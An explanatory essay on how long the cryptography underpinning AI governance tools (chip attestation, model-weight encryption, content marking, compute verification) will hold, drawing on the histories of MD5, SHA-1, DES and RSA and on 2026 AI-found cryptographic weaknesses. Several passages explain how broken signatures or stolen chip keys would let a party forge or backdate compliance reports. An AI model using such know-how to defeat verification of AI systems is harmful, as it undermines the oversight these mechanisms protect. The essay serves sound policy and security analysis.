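# How long the cryptography behind AI governance can be relied on

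## What AI governance asks of cryptography

Cryptography is the use of mathematics to keep information secret, and to show who produced it and whether anyone has altered it. It protects bank payments, software updates and nearly all web traffic. Researchers and governments now want to use it to govern artificial intelligence. AI chips would sign statements about the software they run, developers would encrypt the files that make up a model, companies would mark the images and text their models produce, and inspectors would check how much computing went into training. These proposals work only while the cryptography they use resists attack, and cryptographic algorithms become easier to break over time.

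Suppose that in 2027 a manufacturer sells an AI data centre a chip with a secret key built into it. Under an agreement between two countries, the data centre's owner may train models only below a certain size, and the chip helps to show compliance. It periodically produces a short report on the software it is running and signs the report with the key, and an inspector from the other country checks the signature. In 2037 the chip is still in service, and both governments consult an archive of its old reports.

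If by then somebody can compute the secret key from public data, a forged report will look exactly like a genuine one. The forger can also backdate reports, so archived reports lose their value too unless someone independent recorded the genuine ones as they arrived. The manufacturer cannot easily repair the chip either. NSA (2026), the US signals-intelligence agency, warned on 2 December 2026 that the algorithms used in signatures on firmware (the low-level software that starts a device) and in hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys on which all later checks depend) may be difficult to update over a device's life. Buyers who overlook this may have to replace the hardware. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, but this rule does not cover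 chips bound for commercial data centres.

The warning followed private disclosures by AI companies. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public. They added that the findings do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key algorithms designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Two days earlier, NIST (2026), which sets those standards, had said it was confident in them after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported. The outlook for older algorithms is less certain. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), NIST wants cryptographers to re-evaluate how long quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate, and it will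 soon publish a faster timetable for withdrawing it.

### The building blocks

Cryptographers call their basic components primitives. The simplest to describe is the **hash function**, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Because there are more possible files than fingerprints, some pairs of files must share a fingerprint. Cryptographers call such a pair a collision, and they assume that nobody can find one. If that assumption holds, a developer can make a commitment by publishing a file's fingerprint today and keeping the file private. When the developer reveals the file years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the file is the same.

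A **symmetric cipher** scrambles data with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. AES, the US government's standard since 2001, is the usual choice. Its users assume that no attack is much faster than trying the keys one by one.

**Public-key encryption** lets people communicate privately without sharing a secret beforehand. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related one private. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. Because the two keys are related, an attacker with unlimited time could always work out the private one. In RSA, the oldest system still in wide use, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who factors that product can get the private key. Multiplying the primes is fast, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to factor the result. Elliptic-curve cryptography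 relies on a different problem with the same asymmetry. A large enough quantum computer would solve both problems, so the main post-quantum standards use problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Public-key operations are slow, so most systems use them only to share the key for a symmetric cipher.

A **digital signature** is a value that the signer produces with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. In practice, the signer hashes the message and signs the resulting fingerprint. The signature's security therefore depends on assumptions about both the hash function and the public-key problem, and an attacker may be able to forge a signature if either assumption fails.

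The last component, the **proof system**, lets one party convince another that a computation gave a stated result. Checking the proof takes far less computation than repeating the work. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim. Practical designs rely on hash functions or public-key problems, so they depend on the assumptions above. They are currently expensive to use. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants verification built into AI chips, calls cryptographic methods of this kind "egregiously expensive" for AI work.

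### Assumptions and security levels

A cryptographic assumption is an unproven claim that some computation is infeasible for any attacker. Textbook security proofs can mislead newcomers. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that, for many public-key schemes, these proofs show that an efficient attack would give an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem. Breaking the scheme is therefore at least about as hard as solving the problem, but how hard the problem is remains an open question. Most everyday hash functions and symmetric ciphers lack even this conditional proof, and confidence in them comes from years of serious attacks that failed.

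The security level expresses that confidence as a number. It is the amount of work the best known attack takes, measured in bits, where *n* bits means about 2^*n* operations, so each additional bit doubles the work. Suppose an attacker owns a million machines that each make a trillion guesses a second, for a total of 10^18 guesses a second.

- At 80 bits the attacker needs 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, operations. The machines finish in 1.2 million seconds, which is two weeks.
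- At 128 bits the attacker needs 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, operations. The same machines would run for about 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

Faster hardware closes that gap slowly. If machines doubled in speed every two years, the 48 doublings between the two levels would take 96 years. If a system rated at 128 bits fails within a decade or two, somebody has probably found a better attack than the one its rating is based on.

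Key length and security level are different quantities. A 128-bit symmetric key gives 128 bits of security if guessing is the best attack. A 256-bit fingerprint gives only 128 bits of security against collisions. An attacker who hashes *k* files has about *k*²/2 pairs to compare, each with a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once *k* is near 2^128. RSA needs much longer keys because factoring methods are far better than guessing, and the conventional estimate puts a 3,072-bit RSA key at about 128 bits. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA's December guidance still suggests keys of that size as a stopgap for systems their owners cannot yet upgrade.

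All these ratings describe published attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses they found "have always existed", so the published rating of any affected algorithm was too high for as long as people relied on it.

### Four mechanisms

The 2027 chip uses *attestation*. It hashes the software it is running, combines the hash with its hardware identity and signs the result with a key designed so that nobody can extract it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) explains that the checking party then learns what is running and on which device, without having to trust any of the software on it. IFP would also have chips attest to facts beyond the software they run, for example that a model has passed a safety evaluation or that the chip is in a permitted country.

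*Weight encryption* protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) described a demonstration, built with the startup Mithril Security, in which a custodian leases a model to a borrower it does not trust. The borrower runs the model on its own Intel processors, inside a sealed-off region called an enclave, and cannot read the weights directly. The custodian receives figures on how much computing the borrower does and keeps an off-switch. The builders acknowledged that slow performance and known hardware attacks were obstacles to real use. Schemes of this type typically encrypt the weights with a symmetric cipher and release the key only to a chip that has attested to its software.

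*Content marking* takes two forms. A signed label, such as those in the industry standard C2PA, accompanies an image or video and includes a signature over the content's fingerprint, so a viewer can check which camera or AI service produced it. A watermark is a faint statistical pattern in the content itself, and many designs let only the holder of a secret key detect it reliably.

*Compute verification* checks claims about how much computing a developer used, and for what. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues favour checking computing hardware because it is physical and finite, and with good records the total can be known. The more hardware a state accounts for, the less remains for undeclared work. To account for its computing, a developer can hash snapshots of a model during training and give the hashes to an inspector, who later asks for a few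 snapshots and reruns the training between them.

The periods in the table follow from the purpose of each mechanism. They are estimates, and for some uses the range is wide.

| Mechanism | Primitives | How long the protection must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Hash function, digital signature | The chip's working life, ten years in the example; longer if the parties keep old reports as evidence |
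| Weight encryption | Symmetric cipher, public-key encryption, and the primitives of attestation | From the day an outsider could first copy the encrypted file until the model is neither worth stealing nor dangerous to release: a few years to several decades |
| Content marking | Hash function and digital signature for labels; a secret-key function, often built from a hash function or cipher, for watermarks | As long as anyone may need to know where a file came from; decades for news archives and court evidence |
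| Compute verification | Hash function (for commitments), digital signature, and proof systems if they become affordable | From the first fingerprint to the last check or dispute, possibly the whole life of a treaty |

### The argument for planning ahead

The case for treating this cryptography as something with an expiry date has four premises.

1. The mechanisms depend on cryptographic assumptions.
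2. Such assumptions have often failed within decades.
3. The mechanisms must hold for comparable periods.
4. Replacing the cryptography in a working system is slow.

*Conclusion:* whoever writes the law or treaty, or designs the device, should plan from the start for the day its cryptography fails.

Premise 1 follows from how the mechanisms work, although advocates sometimes write as if it did not. The Future of Life Institute promised "unfalsifiable" cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, but any such proof is reliable only while its underlying assumption holds. Harack and colleagues are encouraged that cryptography already supports verification worldwide on the internet. That comparison has been less reassuring since 5 December 2026, because the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found are in the internet's cryptography.

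How long the cryptography lasts matters even though the hardware around it may well fail first. Chips leak secrets, people bribe technicians, and IFP warns of numerous cheap ways to tamper with monitoring that lacks a foundation in hardware. But someone who opens up one chip generally gets that chip's key, whereas someone who breaks the signature algorithm can forge reports for every chip that uses it, including archived reports.

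Premise 2 is a claim about history, and its truth depends on what counts as a failure. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices. According to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), one describes new ways a quantum computer could attack two of the post-quantum standards, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems. The new attack would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The lattice standards would therefore count as failures if every loss of safety margin does, but not if only attacks that someone could carry out do, and these two definitions would give very different failure rates.

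Premise 3 holds better for some mechanisms than for others. Hurst points out that some of the equipment the NSA had in mind must run for decades. Officials also worry that data collected today could do damage if an adversary decrypts it ten years from now. By contrast, competitors may overtake an AI model within a year or two, and a thief who reads its weights in 2037 may gain little commercially. The premise is stronger where the worry is misuse, because a model that can help someone build a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears.

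The evidence on premise 4 suggests that owners of hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which companies keep their most valuable keys, can be ready for the expected change of algorithm and still be unable to make a different one. *QoeSiGN* (2025), a paper on electronic signatures, holds that these modules usually cannot change algorithms through a firmware update, so manufacturers must build new ones. However, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that Thales, a large maker of such modules, has already added post-quantum algorithms to its Luna line by firmware update. *QoeSiGN* classes the Luna modules as an intermediate case, with one post-quantum signature algorithm available and no general ability to switch if that one fails. IFP asks for AI chips whose firmware their makers can update securely after sale. This would help unless the signature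 protecting the updates has itself failed, in which case an attacker can send updates too.

The harm from a break depends on how long the parties need the reports, how quickly they can replace the cryptography, and whether they have another way of checking. Suppose a break becomes public in 2033 and the parties need four years to replace the affected chips. The inspector then has no trustworthy reports until 2037, and the agreement may have no other way of checking. The same break would do much less harm if the parties could swap the algorithm in a month, or if nobody needed the reports after 2030.

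## What counts as a break, and when a lifetime begins and ends

SHA-1 is a hash function with a 160-bit fingerprint, which the US government standardised in 1995. Its lifetime is 10, 18, 22 or 35 years, depending on which event counts as its end. Early in 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu circulated a method of finding collisions in about 2^69 operations, compared with 2^80 by guessing. Bruce Schneier (2005), in *SHA-1 Broken*, concluded that this more or less finished SHA-1 for digital signatures. NIST went on approving it for new signatures until the end of 2013. Nobody produced a collision until 2017, when Google's search used 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time, according to Valerie Aurora, who charts the lifetimes of hash functions. NIST plans to withdraw SHA-1 completely at the end of 2030.

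The dates differ because cryptography can stop protecting people in four ways.

| How protection ends | What has changed | End date for SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better mathematical attack | Somebody finds a method cheaper than guessing | 2005 on paper, 2017 in practice |
| Key or fingerprint too short | Computers become fast enough to guess | About 2015, for an extremely rich attacker |
| Faulty implementation or stolen key | A device leaks its secret or applies the algorithm wrongly | None for the algorithm; a separate date for each device |
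| Official withdrawal | A standards body stops approving the algorithm | End of 2013 for new signatures, end of 2030 for everything else |

The 2015 date is a rough calculation. According to Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*, a 2017 survey from the developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash, the Bitcoin network was computing about 2^64 hashes every ten minutes by 2014. At that rate, 2^80 hashes take about 15 months. Bitcoin machines cannot compute SHA-1, so the figure only shows how much computing power people had already paid for. MD2, a hash function from 1989, is a clearer example of a function that became unsafe because of computing power alone. Nobody had found a way to produce MD2 collisions faster than guessing, but the survey rates it unsafe from 2010 because its fingerprint is only 128 bits long, so guessing takes 2^64 operations.

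Officials may withdraw a cryptographic method long after it is broken, as they did with SHA-1 signatures, or when no break is publicly known. In December 2026, the NSA issued guidance telling operators of sensitive US systems to find and remove several encryption methods. Matishak and Martin note that the guidance contains no claim that anyone has broken or weakened them. A withdrawal date shows when officials made a decision, and they may have acted on secret knowledge, out of caution or for tidiness.

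The start of a lifetime is easier to date than its end. For SHA-256, the usual hash function today, Electric Coin Company counts from 2001 and others from the finished standard in 2002. Key sizes are harder to date because the original description of RSA allows keys of any length. The lifetime of a particular size can only start when a standard recommends it or people begin to use it.

### Breaks on paper and breaks in practice

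Cryptographers call an algorithm broken earlier than most people would. According to *Hash functions*, a Microsoft Research survey (Mironov, 2005), an algorithm is broken once a known attack beats the generic attacks, which work against any design. A broken algorithm may still be strong enough for some uses. Aurora's chart has separate colours for "broken" and "collision found", and SHA-1 spent about twelve years between the two.

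The lattice attack that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 does not meet the cryptographers' threshold for a break at the key sizes people use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the results two weeks before publication, estimates that the attack needs far more computation than older attacks, which are already infeasible. The new result is asymptotic, meaning it describes how the computation required grows as the problem gets larger. Keegan Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage over older ones only when the lattice's degree, a measure of its size, is extremely large. The standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024.

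The security level of these standards has therefore not changed, but confidence in them may have fallen. Anthropic said its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect better versions of the attack soon, though nobody knows whether those will take less computation at practical sizes.

Whether a break is practical also depends on who is attacking. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, about the undisclosed weaknesses that AI companies had found in cryptography now in use. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit them and said the threat would remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for a treaty on AI training than it may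 be for a bank's customers, because the party with the most reason to forge a chip's report under such a treaty is a government.

### Collisions and second preimages

A hash function must resist several kinds of attack, and it can fail against one while resisting another. In a collision attack, the attacker chooses both files and looks for any two with the same fingerprint. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker must find a different file with the same fingerprint as an existing one. Birthdays show how much harder a second preimage is to find. In a room of 23 people, the odds that two of them share a birthday are slightly better than even. For the same odds that somebody shares *your* birthday, you need 253 other people. For an *n*-bit fingerprint, Mironov estimates that a generic attack takes about 1.2 × 2^(*n*/2) operations to find a collision and 2^(*n*−1) to find a second preimage.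 For SHA-1, that is roughly 2^80 and 2^159 operations.

The historical record shows an equally wide gap between collision and second-preimage attacks. Electric Coin Company found that collision attacks had broken most of the widely studied hash functions by early 2017, but second-preimage attacks had broken only one, Snefru from 1990. For MD5, which millions of systems once relied on, a collision takes about 2^24 operations, well under a second on a laptop. The best second-preimage attack on it takes 2^123 operations and so much memory that the company does not consider it better than guessing.

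Some uses of a weakened hash function therefore survive. The standard example is HMAC, a method of keyed message authentication. Two parties share a secret key, and the sender attaches a short tag to each message, computed roughly as

tag = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ message)),

where H is the hash function, K₁ and K₂ come from the shared key, and ‖ means joining two strings together. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares. Collision searches depend on the attacker being able to compute fingerprints privately, millions of times over, and an attacker without the key cannot compute even one of these. Schneier noted in 2005 that the SHA-1 attack did not affect HMAC, which is also why NIST could end SHA-1 signatures in 2013 and leave other uses until 2030.

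Collisions are dangerous whenever an attacker helps write a file that someone else will sign or rely on, and people easily misjudge this danger. Engineers at VeriSign, a company that issued certificates vouching for websites, thought MD5 collisions could not hurt them. In 2008, researchers prepared a fraudulent certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint as an ordinary one they requested from VeriSign, so VeriSign's signature on the ordinary certificate was also valid on the fraudulent one.

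In AI governance, the effect of a collision attack depends on who writes the file. If a news agency publishes the fingerprint of a photograph, an outsider cannot produce another photograph that matches it, even after collisions become easy to find. A developer who commits to a snapshot of a model in training both writes the file and is the party under inspection. With a weakened hash function, the developer could try to prepare two snapshots with the same fingerprint and decide later which to reveal. The hash function therefore needs to be collision resistant on the day the developer makes the commitment. A collision attack discovered afterwards does not undermine that commitment, because the developer would then have to match a fingerprint already on record.

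### Failures that reach back in time

Encrypted data is the most exposed to a future break, because a spy who cannot read a file today can store it and decrypt it later. Matishak and Martin report that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted information "to decrypt once the capabilities become available". The owner can re-encrypt the original with a better algorithm, but this does not change the spy's copy. A secret that has to last ten years therefore needs an algorithm that will last ten years from the day an outsider could first copy the encrypted data, in transit or in storage.

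Suppose somebody copies a model's encrypted weights in 2027, along with the public-key message that delivered the file's symmetric key. If the public-key algorithm fails by 2037, the thief can recover the key and then the weights, even though the symmetric cipher has not weakened. US deadlines address this danger first. An executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to move to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 2031. Ryan also cites this danger to explain why ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard for sharing keys, has spread faster than the new signature algorithms.

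Once a signature scheme is broken, a forger can produce backdated signatures, so old signatures become doubtful unless there is separate evidence of their date. A timestamping service can supply that evidence by signing a document's fingerprint together with the time. If an inspector can show that a signed report existed in 2029 and that forgery became possible only in 2033, the report is still good evidence. But the timestamp is also a signature, and it becomes unreliable when its own algorithm is broken. Archives have to stamp their holdings again with a newer algorithm before the old one fails, or keep copies that do not depend on cryptography, such as a register that both governments hold. A first stamp added in 2034 would be too late for the report, because it would prove only that the report existed in 2034.

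Doubt also helps a government that has broken the rules. If its chips accurately reported a violation in 2029, it can say in 2037 that someone forged the report, and an inspector without evidence of when the report was made cannot convincingly refute the claim.

A break affects live checks only from the day it happens. In a live check, an inspector sends a chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it, and the inspector learns about the chip at that moment. If forgery becomes possible in 2033, the checks made in 2029 were still reliable when they were made. Once somebody files the signed report as evidence, however, it counts as an old signature.

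### Three hard cases

Suppose a new attack cuts a signature scheme's security level from 128 bits to 100. The attacker with a million machines would then need about 40,000 years to forge a signature, down from 11 trillion. The scheme is broken by Mironov's definition, though nobody can exploit the break. If the machines doubled in speed every two years, it would be 40 years before they could forge a signature in two weeks. That is ample for a chip with a ten-year life, provided the attack never improves. SHA-1's history is a reason not to count on that. Finding a collision takes 2^80 operations by guessing, but it took 2^69 by the 2005 method and about 2^63 by the time of the 2017 search.

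It is sensible to record a theoretical break in the year of the new attack and leave the practical date blank. Owners should keep the scheme out of new long-lived hardware and replace it elsewhere at a normal pace. Discussing the milder lattice result, Ryan warned that people are more likely to expose data by making a mistake in a rushed change of keys or algorithms than by waiting.

The post-quantum signature scheme HAWK weakened suddenly in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours of work, after the scheme had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic estimated that the attack cut HAWK's key strength roughly in half. No system in use depended on HAWK. It was one of nine candidates in a NIST selection process, according to The Hacker News (2026). A count of lifetimes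 from publication includes HAWK as an early failure, while a count from standardisation omits it because it had not been standardised. Including candidates makes cryptography look more fragile. Leaving them out is fairer to the systems that governments would write into a treaty, because the selection process exists to catch such failures.

The second case, an algorithm broken in secret, stopped being hypothetical on 2 December 2026, when the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies' discoveries affect the security of some cryptography in use. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. Neither government has named an algorithm, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. At least one algorithm's lifetime has therefore shortened on some definition, but the public knows neither its name nor its end date. Unofficial accounts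 point to widely used elliptic curves. Soghoian reports that Schneier heard from a reliable source that one of them, P-256, was broken, with the caution that cryptographers mean something different by "broken".

The public date of a break is the latest possible date, and the true one may be earlier. Sometimes the gap later becomes known. SHA-0, the first version of SHA-1, became a US standard in 1993. Two years later the NSA replaced it, saying it had a flaw but not publishing an attack. Outside researchers published collisions about ten years after that, so dating SHA-0's failure from the open literature would overstate its safe life by a decade. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the latest weaknesses before the AI companies did, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. Anthropic and OpenAI found theirs separately, so a third party could have found them too.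 An archivist deciding which old signatures to trust should set the cut-off some years before the announcement.

The last case is a sound algorithm in a compromised device. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University found that a software library in millions of Infineon security chips generated RSA keys that were far easier to factor than their length suggested. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. The lifetime of every key from that library ended in 2017, but RSA's did not, because RSA keys from other sources were as strong as before.

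If somebody extracts an AI chip's key, the failure is limited in the same way. The chip's archived reports become as doubtful as they would if the algorithm were broken, and the owner may never learn when the key was stolen. If the thief takes the manufacturer's master key, which certifies every chip's own key, the damage spreads to the whole product line and looks to an inspector much like a broken algorithm. But the manufacturer can repair it without changing the algorithm, by revoking the stolen key and issuing another, as long as the chips have some trustworthy way to accept the new key.

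## How long MD5, SHA-1, DES and RSA keys lasted

MD5 lasted 12 years before researchers published a collision, and SHA-1 lasted 22. DES, the cipher the US government approved before AES, lasted 20 years before volunteers recovered a key by trying keys one after another. AES and SHA-2, the family of hash functions that includes SHA-256, both date from 2001, and nobody has publicly shown a practical attack on either. RSA, from 1977, is still in use because users kept moving to longer keys as researchers learned to factor the shorter ones.

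DES became breakable as computers got faster, which its critics had predicted when it was new. MD5 and SHA-1 were broken by new mathematics, and nobody could have predicted when that would happen. Faster computers and new mathematics have both made RSA keys easier to break.

### MD5

Ronald Rivest published MD5 in 1992 as a stronger version of his earlier function MD4. A year later, Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found the first sign of weakness, an irregularity in its inner component. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin, of the German government's information security agency, produced a collision in that component, though not in MD5 as people used it. He advised against using MD5 for signatures, but most software kept it because nobody could yet produce two files with the same MD5 hash.

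In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang, Dengguo Feng, Xuejia Lai and Hongbo Yu presented MD5 collisions at the Crypto conference in Santa Barbara. Their attack relied on new mathematics, and a search took about an hour on a large IBM computer. Aurora also credits them with breaking RIPEMD and HAVAL-128 that year. *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA* (Schneier, 2004) explained that all the hash functions in widespread use followed the general principles of MD4, so a method that worked on one was likely to help against the others.

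Schneier wrote that week that the news was "not particularly worrisome" for ordinary users, and he expected nobody to break digital signatures with these techniques soon. He also repeated a saying from inside the NSA: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." Breaking signatures this way took four years. The 2004 method produced two files that had to start with the same text, which limited its use for forgery. In 2007 Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger published a version that let the attacker choose a different beginning for each file, which cryptographers call a chosen-prefix collision. This is much more dangerous because the two files can carry different names or grant different powers.

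The fraudulent certificate of December 2008 used a chosen-prefix collision. The researchers bought a certificate for a single website from VeriSign's RapidSSL brand and forged a second one with the same MD5 hash, so VeriSign's signature was valid for both. The forged certificate made its holder a certificate authority, one of the organisations that browsers trust to vouch for any site. The researchers could have used it to impersonate any bank or mail service to every common browser. The computation took a cluster of about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles a day or two, and the certificates they bought cost under $700 in total. They gave the forgery an expiry date in the past so that nobody could misuse it, and VeriSign stopped signing with MD5 within hours of the disclosure.

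In May 2012 security researchers in Hungary, Russia and Iran reported Flame, a spying program whose makers had done their own unpublished work on MD5 collisions. Flame had infected perhaps a thousand computers, most of them in the Middle East. It spread across local networks by posing as a Windows update, with a signature that Windows accepted as Microsoft's. Its makers forged the signature with an MD5 collision, which was possible because one Microsoft licensing service was still issuing certificates with MD5. The forged certificate dated from February 2010, so it went unnoticed for more than two years.

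Stevens examined the certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had developed their own chosen-prefix technique, different from any in the open literature. That implies a team of skilled cryptanalysts working in secret. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed officials, reported that the United States and Israel had built Flame. Public research had already shown that MD5 was unsafe, so Flame did not shorten the algorithm's recorded lifetime, but it showed how a state would use such a break. The attackers targeted the update channel, and AI chip makers would need such a channel to repair chips already in service.

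### SHA-1

The NSA designed SHA-1, which became a standard in 1995. In February 2005, news began to circulate that Wang, Yin and Yu had found an attack requiring 2^69 operations. Schneier reported it before he could tell whether it was real, because the team had a good reputation. The attack was real, but nobody outside a government could afford to run it.

The date of the first collision then depended on cost, and people forecast it fairly well. In 2012 Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $2.8 million in rented computing that year, $700,000 by 2015 and $173,000 by 2018. In October 2015 Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin put the cost at $75,000 to $120,000 that autumn, a sixth of Walker's 2015 figure or less, largely because graphics processors had turned out to suit the work. In February 2017 Stevens and colleagues at CWI, the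 Dutch national mathematics institute, worked with Google to produce the collision, two PDF files with different contents and the same fingerprint. Mathematical refinements since 2005 had cut the work by a factor of about 64, and faster hardware accounted for the rest of the fall in cost.

Within a day, a developer of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser, added the two PDFs to the project's code repository as a test, and the repository software stopped working properly. It identified files by their SHA-1 fingerprints and could not handle two that matched.

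In January 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1, which is more serious than an ordinary collision. The best published method before 2019 needed about 2^77 operations and theirs needed about 2^63, so nearly all the gain came from mathematics. The search ran for two months on 900 graphics processors and cost about $75,000. They used it to make two encryption keys with different owners' names, such that a third person's signature on one was equally valid on the other. For both MD5 and SHA-1, the first chosen-prefix collision came three years after the first collision. An inspector who learns of the first public collision in a hash function should therefore expect a chosen-prefix collision soon afterwards.

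### DES

People were arguing over DES before it became a standard. IBM designed the cipher, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) proposed it in 1975, and it took effect in 1977 with a 56-bit key. IBM's earlier cipher, Lucifer, had used keys of up to 128 bits. In 1978, a Senate committee found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford argued that the 56-bit DES key was far too short. Such a key has about 7.2 × 10^16 possible values. They estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about 20 hours. The National Bureau of Standards thought such a machine impractical and kept the key length. In 1981 Diffie revised his estimate to $50 million and two days, which a rich government could still afford.

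Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir introduced differential cryptanalysis, and by 1992 they had an attack on full DES that needed about 2^47 messages of the attacker's choosing, compared with an average of 2^55 key guesses by brute force. DES resisted their method unusually well, although many cryptographers had suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the cipher's internal tables. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, explained in 1994 that the team had known the method in 1974, about 16 years before open researchers introduced it, and had kept quiet about it at the NSA's request.

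In 1994 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric recovered a DES key with a different mathematical attack, using 12 workstations for 50 days. His method required about 2^43 blocks of known text, roughly 70 terabytes, all encrypted with one key. Hardly any system of the time produced that much, so these attacks posed little practical threat to DES.

DES became insecure in practice because its key was too short. In 1993 Michael Wiener, of the Canadian company Bell-Northern Research, designed a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. At the end of that year the US government renewed its approval of DES for another five years. In 1997 volunteers pooling their computers over the internet won a $10,000 prize by finding a DES key after about three months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine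 that cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it would have needed about nine days to try every key.

Critics said in 1977 that the DES key was too short, and a public demonstration proved them right in 1998. It is not publicly known whether a government built a machine to break DES before then. Anyone who encrypted a file with DES in 1980 and needed it to stay secret until 2000 could have foreseen the problem, because the number of possible keys was public and the price of computing was falling steadily.

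### AES and SHA-2

NIST chose AES in an open competition. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen submitted the design in 1998, and it became the standard in 2001. In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published an attack that recovers a 128-bit AES key in about 2^126.1 operations, which is about four times as fast as guessing, which takes 2^128. By Mironov's definition, AES has been broken since then. But the earlier example's attacker with a million machines would still need about three trillion years, down from 11 trillion, so AES users had no reason to respond.

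Researchers usually test a cipher by attacking weakened versions of it. AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, and an attack that works against fewer rounds shows how much security margin is left. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos found an improved attack on reduced-round AES, which does not weaken full AES. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes the attack as very different in quality from the HAWK result that Anthropic announced alongside it.

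SHA-2 came from the NSA and has a similar general design to SHA-1, which worried people after 2005. In 2007 NIST opened a competition for a replacement. It saw no specific reason to expect a practical attack but, according to Aurora, feared that a successful collision attack "could have catastrophic effects for digital signatures". The first published reduction in SHA-2's strength came in 2008, but by 2024 the best practical collisions still covered only 31 of SHA-256's 64 steps. The competition's winner became SHA-3 in 2015. It works on different principles, so governments now have a standard alternative that would probably stay secure if SHA-2 were broken. MD5's users had nothing comparable in 2004, because SHA-1 and SHA-2 belonged to the same family as MD5.

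AES and SHA-2 are both 25 years old. The algorithms behind the December 2026 warnings remain unnamed, so an outsider can say only that no practical break of AES or SHA-2 is publicly known.

### RSA from 426 to 829 bits

Attackers have broken the shorter RSA key lengths one after another. The first public test came in Martin Gardner's August 1977 column in *Scientific American*, where RSA's inventors offered $100 to anyone who could decode a message protected by a 129-digit (426-bit) number. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* recalls that Rivest expected this to take 40 quadrillion years with the technology of the day. About 600 volunteers solved it 17 years later, running the search on some 1,600 machines between September 1993 and April 1994.

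The column's estimate was poor from the start, though people often tell this story as a collapse of expert confidence. The inventors' own paper gave a formula for the work needed by the best factoring method then known. At the paper's assumed speed of a million operations a second, the formula gives about 19,000 years for a number of this size. The column's figure was two trillion times larger. The paper recommended 200-digit numbers, for which it calculated 3.8 billion years. A team in Germany factored a 200-digit number in 2005, 28 years after RSA's publication.

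The 1994 volunteers relied on both the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, and thousands of times more computing than one machine of 1977 could supply. By then mathematicians had also developed the number field sieve, which is faster for large numbers. Every record for numbers without a special form has used it since 1996 (Januszewski and Heinrichs, 2026, *CUDA-MPQS*). Records since then have come from better software, more hardware and refinements of that method.

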